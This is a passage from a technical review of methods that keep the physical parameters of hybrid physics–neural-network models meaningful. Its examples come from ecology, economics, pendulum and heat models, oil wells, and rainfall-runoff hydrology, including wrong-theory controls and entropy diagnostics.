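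In simulated hearts, the inferred settings had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ones when the model predicted new recordings. The correlation was 0.26 for a hybrid autoencoder trained by reconstruction, and only 0.30 for a method that used the true equations but was also trained by reconstruction. In a test where the true values of *a* were 0.02 apart, the typical error in *a* was 0.004, compared with 0.014 for the hybrid autoencoder.

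The two hybrid models had similar reconstruction errors, 0.019 for Vadhavkar and colleagues' model and 0.025 for the autoencoder. On new recordings, the error of Vadhavkar and colleagues' model rose only to 0.020, while the autoencoder's rose to 0.035. For values of *a* that had not occurred in training, the advantage in identifying the spread of the signal almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.52.

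They also used recordings from dogs' hearts, inferring the settings from stimulation at three sites and predicting the response to stimulation at the fourth. Their model predicted the signal's arrival time better than any of the alternatives. Nobody knows the true settings for those hearts, so they could check only the predictions, not the inferred settings.

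## Training and estimation methods that protect theoretical parameters

If the data leave a theoretical parameter open, its fitted value depends on how the modeller trains the network. Training can also bias a parameter that the data do determine. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, found both problems in a model of respiration, the process by which plants, animals and soil microbes release carbon dioxide. Ecologists often write its rate as

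R = R_b(X) · Q₁₀^((T − 15)/10)

Here T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius, X describes other conditions such as the season, and R_b is the base respiration, the rate at 15 degrees. Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration is multiplied when the air warms by 10 degrees. If Q₁₀ is 1.5, an ecosystem that releases 2 units of carbon at 15 degrees releases 3 at 25 degrees. Cohrs and colleagues estimated Q₁₀ as a single number and used a neural network to estimate the base respiration.

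A modeller may want to give the network the temperature as well, in case warmth has effects that the exponential misses. But for any positive number c,

R_b · Q₁₀^((T − 15)/10) = [R_b · c^((T − 15)/10)] · (Q₁₀/c)^((T − 15)/10)

and the network can then represent the expression in square brackets. If the true Q₁₀ is 1.5, a value of 2 fits equally well, provided the learned base respiration falls by a quarter for every ten degrees of warming.

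Cohrs and colleagues simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, using real temperature records from Neustift in Austria, and created 100 data sets for each sample size. When they trained Q₁₀ and the network together and gave the network temperature as an input, the estimates averaged 2.1 to 2.3 at every sample size. Training started close to 1.5 each time and moved the estimate away from it. The estimates stayed within a limited range, although the equation allows any positive value. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a range for a valid result.

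When temperature was not among the network's inputs, the estimates of Q₁₀ approached 1.5 as the data grew. Dropout, which disables random connections during training to discourage overfitting, led to substantial overestimates when there were few data, and these shrank only slowly as the sample grew. A likely reason is that base respiration in this simulation is highest in the warm part of the year. If dropout keeps the network from following the full seasonal swing, the fit raises Q₁₀ to account for the rest. A penalty on large weights had a similar effect.

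### Double machine learning in four steps

Cohrs and colleagues avoided this bias with double machine learning, a method from econometrics. Taking logarithms turns the respiration equation into

log R = log R_b(X) + θ · D

where D is (T − 15)/10 and θ is the logarithm of Q₁₀. The estimation then has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict log R from X, without the temperature.
2. Train another model to predict D from X.
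3. Subtract each prediction from the recorded value to get two residuals for every measurement.
4. Regress the residuals of log R on the residuals of D. The slope is the estimate of θ.

Suppose the expected values for a night in May, based on the season alone, are 8 degrees and a log respiration of 0.50, but the observed values are 13 degrees and 0.70. The residuals are 0.5 for D and 0.20 for log R. A slope of 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 corresponds to a Q₁₀ of 1.49. In effect, the method compares unusually warm nights with unusually cold ones at the same time of year.

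Both predictions will contain errors. Let a be the error in the predicted log respiration, b the error in the predicted D, and η the part of D that X cannot predict. With plenty of data, the slope is

[θ · average(η²) + average(a·b)] / [average(η²) + average(b²)]

The prediction errors enter the estimate only as products, so an error of 0.1 in each prediction contributes terms of only 0.01. In a joint fit on the same logarithmic scale, the network's error is not multiplied by a second small error. An error e in its log base respiration shifts θ by −average(e·D)/average(D²), where D is measured from its yearly average.

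For example, suppose the seasonal part of the temperature has a standard deviation of 8 degrees, the unpredictable part has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the true Q₁₀ is 1.5. The table gives the least accurate estimates that errors of a given size can produce.

| Typical size of the errors | Joint fit | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in respiration, 1 degree in temperature | 1.66 | 1.38 |
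| Half as large | 1.58 | 1.47 |

Halving the errors halves the bias of the joint fit but reduces the bias of double machine learning to about a quarter. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

The cancellation could fail if the prediction models fit the noise in the measurements they later predict. Analysts therefore use cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with models trained on the others.

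In the simulations, double machine learning needed less data than joint training to get close to 1.5, and dropout hardly affected it. The method worked with both neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. It takes more computing because the analyst must train several models.

Cohrs and colleagues then used 4,331 real nighttime measurements from Neustift. Plants do not photosynthesise at night, so the carbon dioxide leaving the ecosystem comes from respiration alone.

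| Method | Average estimate of Q₁₀ |
|---|---|
| Joint training, network also receives temperature | 2.8 |
| Joint training, network does not receive temperature | 1.3 |
| Double machine learning | 1.41 |

An earlier analysis of many ecosystems found values of 1.41 ± 0.1. It also controlled for the season, so its agreement with double machine learning is not independent evidence for that choice. Most of the gap between 2.8 and 1.41 comes from keeping temperature out of the base respiration, since joint training with the same restriction gave 1.3. To resolve the ambiguity in the original equation, double machine learning needs the assumption that temperature acts only through the exponential term. Under that assumption, it estimates the term with less bias.

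Once Q₁₀ is fixed, training can no longer change it, so a modeller can safely use temperature as an input to a new network for base respiration. But if this network learns a further effect of temperature, Q₁₀ no longer describes the whole response to warming.

### The causal assumptions

Step 4 gives the effect of temperature only if X contains every important common cause of temperature and respiration. Cohrs and colleagues included the season, represented by the smoothed yearly cycle of sunlight and its rate of change. Rain could be another common cause because it can both cool the air and increase respiration. They describe a sudden rise in respiration at an American grassland when rain ended a two-month drought. If X does not capture the rain, the estimate of Q₁₀ can include some of its effect.

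X can also contain variables that temperature affects. Warm air is often drier, and dry conditions reduce respiration. Cohrs and colleagues included the dryness of the air in X for the real data, so their Q₁₀ is the immediate effect of warming at a given dryness. If they had left it out, Q₁₀ would also have included the effect of the drying. A climate modeller needs to know which effect a published Q₁₀ represents.

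Controlling for more variables can introduce bias. If a variable depends on both temperature and respiration, controlling for it creates a misleading association between them. The same can happen if temperature affects the variable and an unmeasured cause affects both the variable and respiration. To rule out such cases, the analyst has to draw a causal graph before fitting the model, and cannot confirm every arrow from the data alone.

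In the blood-pressure example, orthogonalisation gave age a coefficient of 0.7. Double machine learning divides the variation that age and the image share differently. It would first remove the part of age that the image predicts, and would give a coefficient of 0.4.

The regression in step 4 can also estimate a coefficient function. Cohrs and colleagues used this to separate the carbon dioxide that plants take up from the amount that the ecosystem releases. A tower measures only the net exchange, which they wrote as

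net exchange = −L(X) · f(light) + respiration

L(X) is the efficiency with which plants use light, and it varies with temperature, dryness and season. At 36 sites, the estimates of uptake agreed closely with those of an established method (median R² of 0.96), partly because f was chosen by fitting the same kind of light curve as that method. For respiration, the median was only 0.62. The theoretical guarantees of double machine learning cover L(X) but not the respiration that remains after uptake is removed.

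### Confidence intervals for coefficient functions

Han and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the coefficients their network produced. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, show how to calculate intervals for averages of such coefficients. Their method applies to any theoretical equation that yields a smooth loss for each person, and a network supplies the equation's coefficients θ(x) from the person's characteristics x. The analyst chooses a quantity H to average over people, such as an elasticity or a value of time.

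Averaging H over the network's coefficients carries the network's errors into the result. Farrell and colleagues instead average

ψ = H(θ(x)) − H′(θ(x)) · Λ(x)⁻¹ · ℓ′

where ℓ′ is the derivative of one person's loss with respect to the coefficients. It measures how that person's actual behaviour would change the coefficients. Λ(x) is the average second derivative of the loss for people with characteristics x, and is large when the data are informative about their coefficients. H′ converts the change in the coefficients into a change in H. Statisticians call ψ minus its average an influence function.

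Suppose a bus company gives a discount to a randomly chosen half of its passengers. The discount adds five trips a year per passenger, but a heavily penalised network estimates three for everyone. Passengers with the discount take two more trips than the model predicts. The formula doubles this difference because only half of the passengers received the discount, so the correction is four trips for them and zero for the others. The average correction is two, which raises the estimated average effect from three trips to the correct five. The network's estimate for each passenger stays at three, because the correction changes only the average.

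Analysts again use cross-fitting, sometimes estimating θ(x) and Λ(x) on separate parts of the data. The spread of ψ across people gives the standard error. The program can calculate all the derivatives automatically, even when H has no explicit formula.

Farrell and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which a South African lender sent loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates. Of 40,507 customers, 2,371 applied. They used a logit model whose coefficients came from a small neural network. They estimated that raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers the probability of an application by 0.26 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.35. An ordinary logit gave an estimate of 0.25.

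The correction mattered more for profit. If the lender offered every customer a personalised, profit-maximising rate, expected profit would be 4.95 cents per dollar offered, with an interval from 4.61 to 5.30. This estimate lies outside the interval that Farrell and colleagues obtained without the correction. They attribute the difference to the curvature of the profit function, which turns small errors in the coefficients into large errors in profit.

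These intervals are for population averages, and the coefficient for one customer can be much less certain. Even with the correction, an average value of time can be hard to estimate. Here H is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, so H′ has a term with the square of the cost coefficient in the denominator. If one traveller's cost coefficient is a tenth of another's, that term is a hundred times as large, so a few travellers with small cost coefficients can dominate the correction.

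The intervals are valid only if the theoretical equation is correct for every kind of person. The interest rate must also vary among people with the same characteristics, or Λ(x) has no inverse. The errors in θ(x) and Λ(x) must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows, so that their products shrink faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which ordinary sampling error falls. Farrell and colleagues prove an error bound that implies θ(x) meets this condition if it has more than d/2 bounded derivatives, where d is the number of continuous characteristics. The loan data had two such characteristics, so two derivatives are enough, but ten characteristics would require six.

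If the equation is wrong, the estimated average can have a narrow interval and still not be the quantity the planner needs. Farrell and colleagues point out that finding the best price requires predictions at prices between and beyond those in the data, and that these predictions depend on the equation. In the same loan data, a random forest predicted that demand would stay constant at all higher interest rates, which made the most profitable rate infinite. Farrell and colleagues leave a formal test of the equation to future research and argue that its form should normally come from economic theory.

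### Comparing the full model with the theory alone

A pendulum's frequency affects its motion through a differential equation, so no simple residual regression would recover it. In *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) protect such parameters with penalties. Their encoder infers the frequency from a recording of the swing. The decoder then solves the equation for a frictionless pendulum, with one network adding the missing forces and another adjusting the solution.

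During training, the program compares the full decoder with a version in which both networks are disabled. The network for the missing forces returns zero, and the other passes the solution on unchanged. A term in the loss penalises the difference between the two versions. When a network is added to the theory and the noise is normally distributed, the main part of this penalty is the squared remainder, which APHYNITY also penalises. The comparison still works when a network transforms the theory's output, as long as the modeller can define a sensible version without the network.

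The difference can be small even when the frequency is meaningless, because the theoretical curve could stay near the average of the data for any recording. Takeishi and Kalousis therefore also simulate frictionless pendulums with random frequencies and train the encoder to recover those frequencies. Real recordings include friction and external forces, so the encoder's first stage learns to convert the recordings into frictionless motion, and its second stage estimates the frequency from that motion.

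They tested the method on 1,000 simulated recordings and averaged the errors over 20 training runs.

| Model | Error in reconstructed motion | Error in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Theory and networks, no protection | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Theory and networks, with both protections | 0.363 | 0.229 |

The protected model reconstructed the motion as well as the unprotected one, and its frequencies were as accurate as those from the theory alone, but hardly more so. The penalty favours frequencies for which the frictionless equation fits well on its own, so it can preserve an error that comes from leaving out friction.

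In a second test, on heat that spreads and drifts along a rod, the protections reduced the error in the diffusion coefficient from 0.258 to 0.010. The reconstruction error rose from 0.040 to 0.044, but Takeishi and Kalousis found that finer tuning removed most of this increase.

### Flat minima in the network's weights

The modeller has to design a theory-only version for each new arrangement of networks and equations. Takeishi later proposed a method that works the same way for every arrangement. It adapts sharpness-aware minimization, which other researchers developed to improve predictions on new data. The method looks for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly increase the loss.

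Let θ be the scientific parameters, φ the network's weights and L the loss. At each training step, the program first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

ε = ρ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

where the gradient ∇L is taken with respect to φ only. The program calculates the gradients for both θ and φ at the shifted weights, φ + ε. It then returns to the original weights and uses those gradients to update both. A solution survives this procedure only if the loss stays low at the shifted weights too.

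The method does not shift the scientific parameter θ, because a loss that is flat in θ would mean that many values of θ fit equally well. Shifting θ too made its error ten times larger for a pendulum and almost three times larger for a wind tunnel, but made little difference on four other tasks.

Takeishi justifies searching for flat minima by a preference for simple explanations. A flat minimum is simpler because its weights can be written with fewer digits without harming the fit. If the frequency is wrong, the network may need very precise weights to compensate. Suppose the loss rises as 50s² at distance s from the best weights for a wrong frequency, but only as 0.5s² for the right one. Both fits are perfect at s = 0, but at s = 0.1 the losses are 0.5 and 0.005, so the method favours the right frequency.

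In the idealised version of the method, each parameter value has the score

J(θ) − log V(θ)

where J is the lowest loss that any network weights can reach with that value. V measures how many settings of the weights come close to this loss, counting each according to a prior distribution. If two values fit equally well, the one with more suitable weights gets the lower, better score.

The true value scores best only if its advantage in log V exceeds any wrong value's advantage in fit. Takeishi does not establish when this holds and says the benefit is not guaranteed. Flatness also depends on how a network represents a function, because rescaling a rectifier unit's weights can change flatness without changing the function. Two of the variants Takeishi tested adjust the shift to the size of each weight or the curvature of the loss.

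The table compares the errors in the scientific parameters on four of the six tasks. The third column shows the errors with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. The fourth shows them with a penalty on the network's output if that output is added to the theory, or on the difference between the combined model's predictions and those of the theory alone if it is not.

| Task | No protection | Weight penalty | Output or difference penalty | Flat minima |
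|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, measured angles | 0.0199 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Two reacting chemicals | 0.00093 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Pendulum, images | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

Simpler penalties did better than the search for flat minima in the first two tasks, where the network is added to the theory. The search gave the smallest errors in the last two, where the network transforms the theory's output. The wind tunnel is real, so its errors are differences from a published reference value. The search also gave the closest match for a light tunnel, where the data determine only the relative sizes of nine parameters.

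On the remaining task, an additive model of an oscillator, the output penalty had an error of 0.187, compared with 0.013 for flat minima. The oscillator's force has a linear and a cubic part, but the theory includes only the linear one. As with the stiffening spring, keeping the remainder small probably made the linear term absorb some of the cubic force.

### Prior knowledge of physical parameters

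Engineers often know roughly what a parameter should be before they fit a model. Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020) used this knowledge in *Identifiability and physical interpretability of hybrid, gray-box models* to model the valve that controls the flow from an oil well. The theoretical equation calculates the flow from pressures, temperatures, fluid densities and the valve's open area. In their hybrid model, a network learns how this area depends on the valve's position.

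They gave every physical parameter φᵢ a normal prior with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Training minimises

sum of squared errors + Σ (σ²/σᵢ²) · (φᵢ − μᵢ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. A parameter with a narrow prior pays a large penalty for moving away from its mean. If the data contain no information about a parameter, its estimate stays at the prior mean.

Hotvedt and colleagues first generated noise-free data from the theoretical equation itself.

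| Parameter | True value | Prior | Equation alone, no priors | Equation alone, priors | Hybrid, priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil density | 760 | 800 ± 33 | 979 | 777 | 772 |
| Water density | 1,010 | 1,025 ± 8 | 1,302 | 1,027 | 1,025 |
| Discharge coefficient | 1.0 | 0.9 ± 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.99 | part of the network |

Without priors, the equation alone fitted the data almost perfectly, but the estimated density of water was nearly a third too high. The fit was still good because two errors offset each other. Raising every density by 29 percent multiplies the flow by the square root of 1.29, an increase of about 14 percent, and a discharge coefficient of 0.88 cancels that increase. When Hotvedt and colleagues fixed the coefficient at its true value, the other parameters converged to their true values too.

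With priors, both estimated densities were only about 2 percent too high. The prior for water was 1.5 percent too high and by far the narrowest relative to its mean, so it largely set the scale for the other parameters. In the hybrid model, the learned valve area could compensate for the small error.

They then fitted data from six real wells. The hybrid model reduced the median prediction error from 14.0 to 9.1 percent. The estimated water density was 1,025 in every well, with or without the network. That number is the engineers' assumption, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement. An analyst can check whether an estimate comes from the prior or the data by changing the prior mean and refitting the model. If the estimate moves by the same amount as the prior mean, the data have contributed almost nothing to it.

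The oil densities moved in the opposite direction, to a median of 682 in the hybrid model, more than three prior standard deviations below the prior mean. Either the prior was wrong for these wells, or the density was compensating for an error elsewhere in the equation. Priors on the physical parameters did not protect the learned area either. It fell to zero for some wells, which lacked measurements at some valve positions.

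### A second observed target

A second kind of measurement can separate quantities that the first captures only in combination. If plants take up 20 units of carbon dioxide and the ecosystem releases 5, a tower measures a net uptake of 15, the same as if the amounts were 22 and 7. As Cohrs and colleagues report, Zhan and colleagues found in 2022 that a hybrid model of the two flows could give different answers when training started from different random weights, especially in extreme conditions.

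Photosynthesising leaves give off a faint glow called solar-induced fluorescence, which usually rises and falls with carbon uptake. Zhan and colleagues added a second loss that required the network to predict the fluorescence from its estimate of uptake. An uptake of 22 and a release of 7 would still fit the tower's measurement, but the second loss would penalise an uptake that rose while the fluorescence fell. The resulting estimates varied less between training runs.

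Fluorescence does not measure uptake in units of carbon, so it is likely to tell us more about the timing of uptake than its absolute level. Fluorescence and uptake are also known to be correlated only under normal conditions. During a severe drought, for example, when extra data would help the model most, the correlation may be less reliable and could bias the estimates.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what the modeller has to supply, and each can shift the parameter in its own way.

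| Method | What it needs | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | A parameter that multiplies a known function of a measured driver, and all important common causes | Effects of missing common causes |
| Influence-function correction | A correct equation, and variation in the driver for every kind of person | An accurate average of the wrong quantity if the equation is wrong |
| Penalty on the difference from theory | A version of the model without the networks | Towards the values that fit best without the networks |
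| Flat minima | A distance ρ for shifting the weights | Towards values that are easy for the network to accompany |
| Priors | A mean and standard deviation for each parameter | Towards the prior mean |
| Second target | Another measurement and its relation to the hidden quantity | Errors in that relation |

The modeller must also choose how strongly to apply the penalties, the priors and the search for flat minima. Modellers often choose by prediction accuracy, as Takeishi and Kalousis did, but this can lead to a less accurate estimate of the scientific parameter. In Takeishi's test with measured pendulum angles, the output penalty gave the most accurate frequency of all the methods, but its prediction error was almost five times as large as with no protection. A modeller who compared only predictions would have rejected it. Takeishi suggests fixing the scientific parameter once it has been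 estimated, then retraining the network to improve the predictions.

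## When the network works around the theory

Feng and colleagues warned that a river model with too many parameters that change daily might behave like an ordinary neural network. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested this by giving a network a theory they knew was wrong. If the theory limits what the network can do, a wrong theory should ruin the predictions.

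They compared three rainfall-runoff models. The conventional one, a simplified relative of HBV, has eight parameters and separate stores for snow, soil water, and fast, medium and slow flow to the river. The second has a single store and two parameters, one that controls drainage and one that scales evapotranspiration. The third is deliberately implausible. Rain enters the slow groundwater store first, then passes through a faster store and the soil before reaching the river.

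In each hybrid, an LSTM reads the weather and the fixed attributes of the basin, and supplies a new value for every parameter every day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained the hybrids only on streamflow, using British records from 1980 to 1997, and tested them on the years 1998 to 2008. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues retrained the models for their 2026 study of 671 basins, with these median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies:

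| Theory | Constant parameters, no network | Daily parameters from a network |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Single store | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Implausible | 0.511 | 0.801 |
| None (network alone) | – | 0.865 |

No hybrid had a higher median than the network alone, and the single-store hybrid came closest. In the earlier study, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found medians within 0.02 of these on 669 basins. They calibrated the conventional model separately for each basin, and the implausible hybrid still beat it in 60 percent of them. On 60 basins with little human influence, the single-store hybrid tied with the network at 0.88.

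The single store probably does so well because it restricts the network least. The network can set the store's drainage rate anywhere from 0.2 to 100 percent of the stored water per day, which is enough to reproduce almost any flow. In the conventional model, the slow store can release at most 20 percent of its water in a day. The single-store hybrid's higher score is therefore not evidence that a British river basin behaves like a single store.

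Conservation of water does constrain the network. The conventional hybrid scored below zero, worse than always predicting the mean flow, in 44 basins, compared with only three for the network alone. Most of the 44 were also among the worst basins for the conventional model without a network, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM on its own can correct for rain gauges that read too low, but a model that conserves water can't add the missing rain. The single-store model can partly correct the total by changing its evapotranspiration parameter, which may be another reason for its high score.

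### Water that bypasses the stores

To find out how the implausible model predicted so well, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues plotted its parameters and stores for one basin, 73014. They found that the network had rerouted the water without changing any equation.

As in HBV, the share of incoming water that passes straight through the soil store is the fraction of the soil's capacity already filled, raised to the power β. Suppose the soil holds 80 mm of water and another 20 mm arrives. With a capacity of 400 mm and a β of 2, 4 percent of the new water, or 0.8 mm, passes through. If the capacity is 80 mm, the soil is full and all 20 mm passes through. With constant parameters, the capacity in basin 73014 was 399 mm. The network lowered it to an average of 84 mm and raised and lowered it with the amount of water in the soil, so the soil was nearly always full and additional water passed straight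 through.

The network handled the groundwater store differently, adjusting the drainage rate so that the water level hardly changed. A store with a constant level releases as much water as it receives. During a flood in January 2005, the network raised the drainage rate sharply so that the store released enough water to match the peak. Water still took a day to move from one store to the next. As a whole, the implausible model behaved much like a single store with a delay.

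A soil's capacity is the most water it can hold, and it should stay about the same from week to week. In this hybrid, the parameter called capacity instead rises and falls with the soil's current water content. Its name, unit and place in the equation are correct, but a hydrologist who used it to estimate how much rain the soil could absorb before a flood would be badly misled.

The same thing happened to the conventional model in this basin, although its structure is reasonable and it already predicted well with constant parameters. The network stopped using the slow groundwater store and apparently sent most of the water through the fast one. This improved the predictions only slightly, and the predicted river flow did not show this change.

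A parameter can change over time without the network bypassing the theory. In basin 15016, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that the soil parameters of the conventional hybrid rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones, and that groundwater drained faster in wet periods. They point out that water does move more slowly through dry soil. In basin 9002, by contrast, most of the parameters jumped from day to day, and the network raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the jumps to the network compensating for missing processes, because it can influence the predicted flow only through the parameters.

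### Tests with known equations

With real rivers, nobody can say what the parameters should have been. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore generated streamflow from a single store with the equation

Q = S^β / k

where S is the stored water. They set β to 1.2 and k to 24, and multiplied evapotranspiration by a factor α of 0.8. They then trained LSTMs with several different theories on this flow. All the hybrids fitted it almost perfectly, so their prediction scores could not show which theory was right.

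When the network had the true equations, it returned nearly constant parameter values of 0.8, 1.2 and 24, although it could change them every day. This is a stronger result than an ordinary parameter-recovery test gives, because that test holds the fitted values constant by design.

A second theory had the true equations plus an unnecessary parameter, a minimum amount of storage below which no water flows out. The network set this minimum to zero and again found the correct values for the other three parameters.

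With wrong equations, the parameters varied. One of the wrong theories used a linear store, Q = S/k, with an overflow limit. To reproduce the true flow without overflowing, this store needs

k = S/Q = 24 / S^0.2

which is about 15 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. The network did raise k at low flows and lower it at high flows. A hydrologist might take this for a real change in how the basin drains, but the true k never changed. The pattern came entirely from the missing exponent.

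These tests had no measurement noise, and the networks received the exact rainfall that had produced the flow. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues expect equifinality to be a greater problem with real data. Constant parameters are also weaker evidence if changing them would have done little to reduce the network's prediction error.

### Measuring compensation with entropy

Inspecting plots for 671 basins is slow, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues wanted a number for how much the network has to do. They first rescaled each daily parameter to run from 0 to 1 over its permitted range. Each day then becomes a point with one coordinate per parameter. The more the parameters vary from day to day, the more the points spread out.

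Entropy measures this spread. For a probability density p(x), it is

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

A parameter spread evenly over its whole range has an entropy of 0. If it covers a tenth of the range, the entropy is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and if it is constant, the entropy is minus infinity. The density is unknown in practice, so the researchers estimated the entropy from the distance between each point and its near neighbours.

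This first version ranked the theories wrongly, giving the one with the superfluous parameter a lower entropy than the true theory. Adding any nearly constant parameter lowers the entropy, so a modeller could improve a theory's score by adding parameters that do nothing. For example, two independent parameters that each cover a tenth of their range have a joint entropy of −4.6. Adding a third that covers only a thousandth of its range lowers the total to −11.5, even though the first two vary as much as before.

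Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the parameters. Every LSTM in the synthetic tests had ten hidden states between −1 and 1, regardless of how many parameters it computed. An LSTM used without a theory also has hidden states, so their entropy can serve as a baseline. If adding a theory lowers the entropy below this baseline, the theory has made the network's task easier, but if the entropy rises, the network is probably compensating for the theory.

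On the synthetic data, this version gave the expected order. The true theory had the lowest entropy, followed by the theory with the superfluous parameter, the network alone, the linear store with an overflow limit, and finally a theory with two linear stores.

For the British basins, each LSTM had 64 hidden states, and the order was less reassuring:

| Model | Median entropy of the hidden states |
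|---|---|
| Network alone | −151.2 |
| Implausible hybrid | −128.2 |
| Conventional hybrid | −113.1 |
| Single-store hybrid | −111.0 |

The network alone had the lowest entropy in 91 percent of the basins, so the theories rarely made the task easier. The conventional hybrid had the lowest in only eight basins, and its median was higher than the implausible hybrid's. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues attribute this difference in medians to how easily the network could adapt the implausible hybrid's chain of stores into something useful. The single store was too rigid to adapt in this way, so the network had to keep correcting it.

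The measure alone therefore can't identify the right theory. An anonymous referee objected that entropy measures variability, not correctness, and that noisy data could also make the parameters vary. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2025), in an *Author's response*, maintained that low entropy indicates an adequate theory. Their published paper is rightly more cautious, saying that low entropy can also occur when the network has rewritten the theory. A modeller has to look at the parameters and the stores to tell the two cases apart.

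The referee also objected to letting all eight parameters change daily, so the researchers trained a version of the conventional model in which only β did. Its predictions were slightly better than with constant parameters, but its entropy was higher than when all eight changed. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues suggest that the network was using β to correct the whole model. When only one parameter can change, it may have to absorb errors from the rest of the model.

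### Agreement with soil moisture data

The referee also asked how hybrid models could agree with data they weren't trained on if the network had really ignored the physics. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had already checked for such agreement by comparing the water in each model's soil store with the soil moisture in ERA5-Land, a global data set.

| Model | Median correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|
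| Conventional, no network | 0.86 |
| Conventional hybrid | 0.86 |
| Implausible hybrid | 0.85 |
| Single-store hybrid | 0.82 |

The 0.86 alone doesn't show that the conventional hybrid represents the soil correctly, because the implausible hybrid, in which rain reaches the soil from the groundwater, did almost as well. *Reply to RC2 'Comment on egusphere-2025-1699'* (Alvarez Chaves, 2025) explains that soil gets wetter when it rains and dries out when it doesn't, so almost any store that receives rain and loses water to evaporation will show the right pattern.

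The comparison has other weaknesses. A referee of the 2024 study noted that ERA5-Land soil moisture is itself computed by a model, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues accepted. The referee added that correlation is a weak measure for data with a strong yearly cycle. Correlation also ignores amounts, so it would stay the same if a network cut each day's soil water to a fifth.

In basin 73014, the water in the implausible model's soil store could rise and fall at the right times even though the store's capacity had lost its meaning. A comparison with the soil's degree of saturation (its water content divided by its capacity) would probably have exposed the problem, because the network kept this ratio close to one.

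An LSTM without any theory can also provide soil moisture estimates. Lees and colleagues trained a small model to read soil moisture from an LSTM's internal states, and reached a median correlation of 0.90 over the same test period. Their method needs some soil moisture data for training, which the hybrids don't. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that access to unobserved quantities is the remaining advantage of their hybrids, since their streamflow predictions were no better. This advantage is real, but a user needs better evidence than a correlation of 0.86 before relying on those quantities.

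### Replies in defence of hybrid models

Two other referees, Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, thought the 2026 study by Álvarez Chaves and colleagues judged hybrid models too narrowly. In their public review, they argued that many hydrologists value physical constraints even when the predictions don't improve, because the constraints help them study evapotranspiration, soil moisture and other processes. Álvarez Chaves's team agreed that hybrids have these uses, but replied that a modeller first has to check whether the constraints still hold, because otherwise the names of the stores don't reliably indicate what they contain.

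The anonymous referee proposed training on evapotranspiration, snow and soil moisture as well as streamflow, and asked whether the implausible model would still do as well. It would probably do worse, because a bypass that leaves streamflow unchanged may still put the wrong amount of water in the soil or snow, and a loss on either would penalise that. The benefit would depend on the target, though, and the timing of soil moisture would add little because the implausible model already gets it nearly right. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues left this experiment to future work.

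The referee also suggested testing the models in basins without flow records, because a network that has only memorised the patterns of its training basins should fail there. The reply was that a network would overwrite the theory during training, so the training basins are the natural place to look for this. Neither study tested the implausible hybrid in basins outside its training set.

Even success in new basins would leave some doubt about the parameters. In *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) used networks that computed HBV parameters from 30 attributes of American basins. When they shuffled the attributes among the basins, the score in new basins fell from 0.62 to 0.42. However, a network given only latitude and longitude did about as well in new basins as one given the 30 correct attributes. They conclude that the network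 mainly used the attributes to identify where a basin was, then gave it parameters typical of the region. A network can predict well this way without having learned how clay or slope affects drainage. Acuña Espinoza, who reviewed the paper, replied that the drop after shuffling shows that the network had learned some meaningful relationships.

Poudel and Steinschneider propose keeping the parameters constant over time. A network can still give each basin its own values, but it can't empty a store just before a flood or change the soil's capacity with the weather. They found that such models can compete with those that use daily parameters. In one of their models, an LSTM produced different parameters for different stretches of weather. Replacing these with the last set of values did not change the accuracy, even when the parameters could vary daily. They concluded that the variation reflected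 equifinality rather than changes in the basin. They don't extend this conclusion to the models of Feng and colleagues or Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, which use each day's parameters to simulate that day.

Keeping parameters constant prevents compensation over time, but other kinds remain possible. Poudel and Steinschneider run 16 copies of HBV side by side, with a total of 320 parameters, and errors in one copy can offset errors in another. In his review, Acuña Espinoza asked whether anybody could interpret so many parameters and stores. Poudel and Steinschneider agreed that claiming full interpretability would be overselling the model. They still see an advantage over an ordinary network, because the model conserves water, its internal quantities often agree with satellite data, and hydrologists can apply diagnostic methods they developed for older models. The agreement with satellite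 data would be more convincing if a model with the wrong structure failed to match the same data.

### Checks on a learned parameter

A wrong-theory control is the most informative check in these studies, and it takes little extra work. The modeller trains a second hybrid with the same network and data but with equations that cannot be right, then runs the same tests on both. Only the difference between their results counts as evidence for the theory. In the soil moisture comparison, that difference was 0.01. The control must be about as flexible as the real model, because otherwise it could fail for being too rigid rather than for being wrong.

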